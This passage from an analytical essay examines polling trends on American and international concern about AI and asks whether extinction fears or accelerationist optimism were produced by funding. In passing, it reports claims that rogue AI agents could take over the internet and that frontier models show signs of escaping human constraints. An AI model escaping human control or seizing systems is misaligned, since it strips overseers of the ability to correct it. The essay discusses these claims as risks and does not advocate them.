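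The attendees had chosen to come to a talk on human extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no comparison group, and attendees answered the second survey immediately after hearing Soares. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, so the results would miss anyone who left unconvinced. Soares also had a stake in the outcome as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. The survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change some newcomers' views, but it can't show how long the change lasts.

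### How opinion has changed since 2022

Polls that repeat a question show how opinion changes over time. Since December 2022, Pew has asked Americans in the same words whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. The figures for age groups come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

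| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

National concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely changed since. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. In 2021, using a slightly different question, Pew found that 37% were more concerned than excited, so opinion was probably steady before ChatGPT.

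Other American polls show a more recent rise. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the recent rise only returned it to about its 2023 level. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) in which the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. Because that comparison also starts in 2025, some of the rise may be a return to earlier levels.

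Repeated surveys elsewhere show that people can become more worried about AI and more convinced of its benefits at the same time. In Ipsos surveys cited in Stanford University's AI Index, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by ten points in Germany and France between 2022 and 2024, and by eight in Britain and Canada. Across all the countries Ipsos surveyed, the share who said such products made them nervous rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, to 52%. Two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the share of people who would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it grew from 62% in late 2022 to 72% two years later.

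A political divide has appeared in the United States since 2024, when Battiston and colleagues did not find one. In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans were still almost equally likely to see serious risks for society (49% and 47%), according to *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differed, which may explain some of the gap.

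Liberals and conservatives also differ in how much they worry about AI causing human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Warnings alone cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups could hear them. Liberals may have come to associate AI with Trump and his allies in the industry, or the two groups may follow news media that cover the warnings differently.

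### How wording and sponsors change the answer

Eom and colleagues' survey of 2,519 American adults shows how easily a pollster could produce a chosen headline. Almost 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, but 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Similarly, 66% thought AI would help humanity "push beyond its current limits", and 59% thought it would cross boundaries that nobody should cross. An accelerationist and an opponent of AI could each quote a majority from it. The University of Wisconsin ran the survey with money from its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute, and published the answers to all of these questions.

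Advocates' polls often present only one side of an argument. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, had YouGov ask 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and 70% did, according to Kestin and Soares. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and this one also compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A fairer test would also have offered an opposing view, such as that governments should deal with present harms first. Agreement also depends on who is asked, since only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024.

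The Institute for Family Studies, one of the groups behind the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, has published polls under headlines saying that Americans want AI safeguards by 9 to 1 and reject pre-emption by 3 to 1. Toscano and Stone (2026) present another of its polls in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. For that poll, the institute surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, and added a national sample. Toscano and Stone openly oppose pre-emption and accuse Republican leaders of trying to "jam" it into law.

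The institute's results could still be right, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws suggests that pre-emption had few committed supporters. But ratios like these don't show how many people have no opinion. A ratio of 3 to 1 against pre-emption could mean that 75% oppose it and 25% support it, or that 45% oppose it, 15% support it and 40% don't know.

Even neutral questions can produce puzzling answers about advanced AI. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* Only 28% expected AI and robots to do every type of job as well as people, but 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Someone could consistently expect a superintelligence that can't match people at some jobs, such as plumbing, but it seems more likely that many respondents had a vivid picture of runaway machines and had thought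 less about what AI would have to be able to do first.

### Why opinion moved more than the experiments suggest

Warnings may have contributed to the 14-point rise in national concern even though a set of headlines moves readers by only a quarter of a point. Most of these experiments took place in 2024, when many participants had already heard the warnings. Suppose a warning raises concern by 15 points among people who have never heard it and has no further effect on anyone else. If 80% of participants have already heard it, an experiment will find an average effect of only 3 points (0.2 × 15), even if the warning had a large effect on the country earlier.

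People outside experiments may also hear a warning many times, from friends or from scientists they trust, whereas participants read a few short texts once. The effect of a single statement fades, so repetition probably matters. But it can't be the whole explanation, because warnings continued after 2023 while Pew's national figure hardly moved.

The timing of the 2023 rise fits several causes. ChatGPT was spreading, newspapers were covering its effects on schools and jobs, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared between Pew's two surveys. No experiment or poll separated their effects.

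Personal experience of AI seems a poor explanation for what has happened since. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, and about a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). National concern stayed level as use grew. Experience may still worry some people and reassure others, which could leave the overall level of concern unchanged.

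Concern about jobs is the best candidate explanation for the recent change in young adults' views of AI. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in Gallup's polls, while the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. These figures fit the message test, in which jobs ranked first, and Menon and Zhang's finding that forecasts of job losses raise concern. But the two trends could have a common cause, such as young people's general pessimism about their prospects.

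Data centres have given people another reason to dislike AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% who named job losses. But Pew's measure of national concern rose only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, within the margin of error. Data centres may therefore have strengthened existing opposition more than they created new worry.

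News stories can attract attention quickly when they involve a recognisable person. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The pause letter and the extinction statement had not produced a similar rise. Political advertising is a weaker explanation for the increase, since most of the pressure groups' spending came in 2026 and many of their advertisements barely mentioned AI. Searches measure interest, though, and people who look up a topic may not change their minds about it.

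Greater concern also doesn't make AI a priority for voters. In May 2026, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* noted that AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, although it had been rising faster than any other issue in January. This is one reason politicians can feel little pressure to pass regulation even when a large majority favours it in a poll.

### The warnings of September 2026

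On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Within days, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The BBC, CBS and The Guardian covered the story, and it reached people who did not follow AI policy. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and jobs, read the warnings just after taking her children to school and said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother" (Shammas, *Parents confront a new fear*, 2026). Her reaction suggests that the message test separated extinction from children too sharply, because a parent may hear a warning about extinction as a warning about their children.

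Pollsters responded quickly. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Both probably refer to the Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, although people worried much more about humans using AI to harm each other.

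In October 2025, before these warnings, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The three polls measured likelihood, risk and concern, so 53%, 63% and 73% don't show a rapid rise. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could truthfully call it unlikely, a moderate risk and a serious concern. Landymore's headline used the word "terrified", which is stronger than anything these polls measured.

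Comparisons that use the same question are more informative but still don't isolate the effect of the September warnings. YouGov reported that concerns were rising quickly in its 18 to 21 September poll, but the midterm campaign was under way and Trump had just called fears of extinction a hoax, which may have encouraged people to answer along party lines. The rise in concern about extinction among liberals could have happened at any time since 2023.

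Even after the new attention, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Many also kept using it. SmarterArticles describes people reading that AI might kill them and then asking a chatbot to draft an email, and notes that 85% of chatbot users in the October 2025 poll found the tools at least somewhat helpful. Their fear could still be sincere, because one person who stops using a chatbot has no noticeable effect on the risk.

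All these polls took place within about three weeks of Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether the warnings had a lasting effect. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effect of one political statement had disappeared after two months. The September warnings may have been more memorable because they came from company insiders and reached people through many outlets, but pollsters would have to repeat the same questions to find out.

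## Is any side's message a product of its funding?

Money has helped to spread both the fear that AI could cause human extinction and accelerationist optimism, but both are older than the funding said to have produced them, and both have supporters who gain nothing from it. Each camp still attributes its opponents' views to funding. Some critics say AI companies spread fear of extinction because it is good for business. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said a few rich donors had manufactured that fear. Others regard accelerationist optimism as a sales pitch by venture capitalists.

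Accusations like these usually combine three claims, that the speakers don't believe what they say, that money helped their message reach more people, and that the message is false. A critic can be right about one and wrong about the others. For example, a scientist may sincerely believe a message that reached millions of people only because a donor paid for the publicity. A danger may also turn out to be real even if the executive who warned of it was being cynical.

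If a financial interest had produced a view, we would expect few people to have held it before the interest existed, and few people without the interest to hold it now. We would also expect the sponsors to lobby for whatever benefits them, even when this conflicts with what they say, and to change their message when their interests change.

### Do AI companies promote fear of extinction for profit?

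Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this accusation for AlgorithmWatch in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril contrasts tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, with AI companies, which point to a harm that has not happened yet. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the extinction statement, seconds before praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

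Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Both critics also had commercial interests, since Meta gave its models away and strict licensing could have hurt Ng's start-ups.

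*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety research can help companies avoid binding rules without anyone lying, whatever the researchers intend. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerous, and they describe those tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises look sufficient. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies call the same science "nascent", or too young to legislate on. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary system more credible. Amodei used the word "nascent" about California's SB 1047, and OpenAI had used it a year earlier.

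Both descriptions can be honest, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too crude to write into law. Yew and Judge accept this, and they don't argue that the safety techniques fail. They hold posts at a Berkeley research centre founded by Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, so criticism like theirs does not come only from people who dismiss extinction risk. But some of their best examples of companies influencing the law have nothing to do with extinction. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was important for innovation, and the final Act exempted much of it.

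The fear of losing control of machines is much older than AI companies such as DeepMind, which began in 2010, and OpenAI, which began in 2015. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and said it would be safe only if the first of these machines was docile enough.

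Kayser-Bril argues that officials, at least, used to ignore such ideas, and that neither American documents from 2016 nor European ones from 2021 listed societal collapse among AI's risks. This is too sweeping, because the Obama White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described the fear that superintelligent machines could drive humans extinct. It concluded that such concerns should have little influence on current policy. Officials had therefore considered the idea before 2023, but felt able to set it aside.

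Kayser-Bril also calls it duplicitous that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused. This is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed that letter.

### How the companies' leaders changed their message

Sam Altman's public statements are a good test because he warned about superintelligence before he had any AI to sell.

| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI at the time |
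|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Did not exist yet |
| May 2023 | Signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for a licensing agency | Had released ChatGPT six months earlier |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Was growing quickly |
| September 2024 | Published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that did not mention extinction | Was about to raise $6.6 billion |
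| May 2025 | Told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous | Was lobbying against state AI laws |
| September 2026 | Agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" | Had put off its stock-market listing, while Congress faced demands to act |

Altman's 2015 warning is the best evidence that he was once sincere, although he co-founded OpenAI later that year and the warning may have helped him recruit. After that, his emphasis changed in ways that often suited the company. But he played down the risk of extinction while OpenAI was raising billions, the opposite of what we would expect if he were using fear to attract investors. A cynic could reply that OpenAI needed the warnings only to get started. He may also have changed his mind as he saw how the models behaved.

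Amodei's emphasis has changed too. He wrote his optimistic 2024 essay partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word warning about AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as "a positioning statement", which it could be even if Amodei believes what it says.

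The journalist Garrison Lovely made the best-known case against this accusation in late 2024. He argued that if fear of extinction helped technology companies, the richest ones should spread it, but most of them play it down. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, Lovely found only Musk saying explicitly that AI threatened human existence. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm, so he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

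Lovely's argument counts against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker against a charge aimed only at OpenAI and Anthropic, because a young company that needs to look powerful has different interests from an established one that sells advertisements or chips worldwide. For those two companies, Lovely relied partly on an anonymous employee who had discussed the subject privately with most of the relevant people and thought their concern was usually genuine.

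The companies' lobbying looks more like an attempt to avoid binding rules than to make them expensive for rivals. A company that wanted to use fear to shut out rivals would push for strict licences, but OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 and supported a federal ban on state AI laws. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies welcomed federal safety testing because it depended on their own expertise, then fought even California's narrow requirements. Anthropic sells much the same product as OpenAI but took different positions on the same bills, so a shared commercial interest cannot have determined both companies' policies.

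Talk of extinction does not seem to have prevented rules on present harms either. Experiments have found little sign that it distracts individual readers. Arvind Narayanan, who once argued that it was a distraction, has since said he was wrong. In his view, campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms have often helped each other, starting with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Any executives who hoped that warnings would spare them regulation in Europe were disappointed, because the AI Act passed with duties for makers of general-purpose models that the Commission had not included in its original draft.

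### A slowdown as a test of sincerity

Events since September 2026 offer a better test, because company leaders promised to do something that would cost them money. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay saying that developers needed to pace their progress and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the internet within as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He also said the industry should put egos and competition aside, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

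The timing gives critics good reason for suspicion. Legislators were begging the House speaker to keep Congress in session so they could act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

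Anthropic has partly met that challenge. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend it if progress on safety was too slow, and that Anthropic urged the federal government to take the power to pause training.

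A six-week delay is a real but small sacrifice in a race where models improve every few months, and the company's existing products stayed on sale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. The rise fits the theory that caution is good marketing, but investors may simply have thought that a safer company is worth more, and shares that had been trading for less than two weeks could have moved for other reasons. A longer delay that let a competitor take customers would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

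Amodei has given a reason for not stopping altogether despite his worries. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China's projects allows, because otherwise those projects would overtake them. The argument is coherent, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

Other companies that profit from AI reject the slowdown entirely. Three days after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips for nearly everyone's training runs, so Huang's message fits his company's interest more closely than Amodei's fits Anthropic's.

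### Did a few donors manufacture fear of AI?

Sacks called the safety movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In the post that Roytburg describes, he argued that "propaganda money" from donors linked to effective altruism had produced the public's distrust of AI. He has a point that a few donors pay for much of the movement's work. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose tally of their giving he cited, describes the movement as "top down" rather than grassroots.

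His evidence that this money changed public opinion was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey in Stanford's AI Index, but the rest of that survey does not support him. Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) were about as sceptical as the United States, although neither is a centre of the donors' campaigns. The American share also rose four points from 2022 to 2024, while the donors were spending heavily and the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news.

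Other polls do show that Americans' concern rose sharply in 2023, but the rise has several possible causes, and many Americans were worried even before ChatGPT. What people fear is also a problem for Sacks. Matthew Adelstein, the student quoted by Roytburg, pointed out that people's worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". In the safety campaigners' own message test, warnings about extinction ranked last.

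The accusation is stronger if it is about what officials and journalists hear. Donors paid for the survey that produced the often-quoted 5% median estimate of the chance of extinction, and Vitalik Buterin made a large gift to the institute that organised the pause letter. Without this money, fewer people would have heard these arguments so soon. But the donors had no obvious commercial reason to spread fear, since Tallinn and Moskovitz had stakes in Anthropic to protect.

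Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that AI could greatly accelerate science but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Adelstein answered that the fact that some wealthy people believe in a risk is no argument against it. Both replies are reasonable, but we can't tell from either how much influence the money bought.

### Warnings from people the donors do not fund

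Some of Sacks's colleagues became more worried about AI without help from safety philanthropists. In February 2025 Vice President Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. By May 2026 the administration was discussing government reviews of new models before release, an idea it had mocked under Biden, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Platformer attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had become good at finding ways to break into computer systems. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but much of the reporting comes from The New York Times.

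White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, so if the company's marketing had influenced them too, as a cynic might say, it did not help the company carry out that plan. The officials feared cyberattacks, a narrower concern than the donors' fear of extinction.

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that went further. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI internationally, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language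 on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网 (2026), repeated the passage word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, so the wording was probably deliberate.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and it comes after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The essay calls for AI to remain under human control but not for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. China also has an interest in the warning. The essay criticizes unilateral export controls and "small circles" of countries that write rules without the United Nations, and a danger that no country can handle alone supports China's case for a larger role.

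But those interests are nothing like the ones Sacks described. American philanthropists could hardly have bought a warning in the Party's main theoretical journal. They may still have influenced it indirectly, since the idea of an intelligence explosion came from Western writers and donors have paid for much of the recent research. The essay is therefore better evidence that people can accept the argument without that funding than that they would have thought of it independently.

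China's official AI safety framework of September 2026 also lists loss of control among the risks, according to Nicolas Miailhe, a safety advocate interviewed in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned about unchecked AI development in his final address to the General Assembly that month.

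If the Chinese public is as optimistic as Sacks's poll suggests, China is also an example of official warnings without widespread public fear, so such warnings evidently do not create alarm by themselves.

### Is optimism about AI a venture capital sales pitch?

Platformer summarises the Trump administration's case for AI as "get rich and beat China", and says it came from venture capitalists' offices. The people making that case often have a lot to gain. Andreessen invests in AI developers, and Sacks ran a venture capital firm before he took charge of the administration's AI policy. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks had helped write policies that aided his Silicon Valley friends and many of his own investments. NonZero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* notes that the newspaper didn't allege anything illegal, but says the central charge is obviously true.

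The lobbying fits this accusation well. Andreessen's firm asks for rules on users and as few as possible on developers, as an investor in developers would. Platformer reports that Sacks pressed for looser controls on selling advanced chips to China, which suits American chip companies but seems to conflict with a promise to beat China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the two positions are not contradictory.

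Accelerationist optimism did not begin as a pitch for AI funds, though. The extropians were celebrating technology without limits in the late 1980s, decades before anyone could invest in a language model. The history of e/acc fits the accusation better. In 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos, who launched the movement in 2022, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded an AI hardware company that same year. But some accelerationists clearly believe what they say. Verdon accepts in his notes that intelligence may leave humanity behind, which would be a poor sales pitch. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist" in private, where he had nobody to sell to.

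Milder optimism is also common among people with no money in AI, including the four in ten Americans who told Ipsos that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Far fewer of them may want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Polls show that Americans want a slower pace, which suggests that this stronger view depends more on its wealthy supporters.

Sacks called the Times report a "nothing burger". In a post quoted by Gizmodo, Andreessen praised him for having "selflessly volunteered" for public service, and the chief executive of Salesforce called the article close to sabotage. These replies defend Sacks's character but do not address whether his policies helped his investments. A better defence of the investors is that people put money into things they already believe in. Someone convinced that AI will cure diseases might well start a fund to pay for it, just as someone who fears extinction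 might pay for safety research.

Sacks has also made arguments that anyone can check. In August 2025 he said that people were still in control of AI and that predictions of mass job losses were overhyped (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). He did not change his mind after the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, and warned again that adversaries would catch up. His interests had not obviously changed either, so either conviction or self-interest could explain his consistency.

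### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Companies spread fear of extinction for profit | Donors manufactured fear | Optimism is a venture capital pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view was rare before the interest existed | Mostly wrong: the argument dates from at least 1951, though it was long a minority view | Wrong: many Americans were worried before the best-known campaigns | Mostly wrong: the optimism is older than AI investing, though e/acc began alongside its founder's company |
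| Sponsors lobby for what benefits them | Right about avoiding binding rules, mostly wrong about shutting out rivals | Mostly wrong: donors fund campaigns that could reduce their own wealth | Right |
| The message changes with the interest | Partly right: Altman's emphasis often suited OpenAI, but he reassured people while raising money | Wrong for Tallinn, whose stake in Anthropic did not stop him calling for a halt | Unclear: the main interests have not changed |
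| People without the interest rarely hold the view | Wrong: academics give extinction the same median chance as industry researchers | Wrong: *Qiushi* is one example | Wrong for general optimism, possibly right for maximum speed |
| The speakers are insincere | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
| Money amplified the view | Yes, though warnings also came from unpaid critics | Yes, more among specialists than the public | Yes, especially in Washington |

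Two of the accusations also undermine each other. One is that people who profit from AI spread fear, and the other is that they spread optimism. Each could be true of different companies, for instance if market leaders wanted barriers to entry and investors in start-ups wanted none. But Nvidia and Meta are giants that have resisted talk of doom, and Anthropic was warning about catastrophe when it was small. If a commercial interest in AI can explain either message, we can't predict which one someone will spread just from knowing that they have such an interest.

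The table contains no evidence on whether AI could kill everyone, or whether slowing it down would cause more deaths than it prevented. People have to argue about those questions directly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, directly addresses the accelerationists' claim that countries must drop safeguards to win the AI race. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems, but argues that removing safety rules would expose every competitor to the same dangers.
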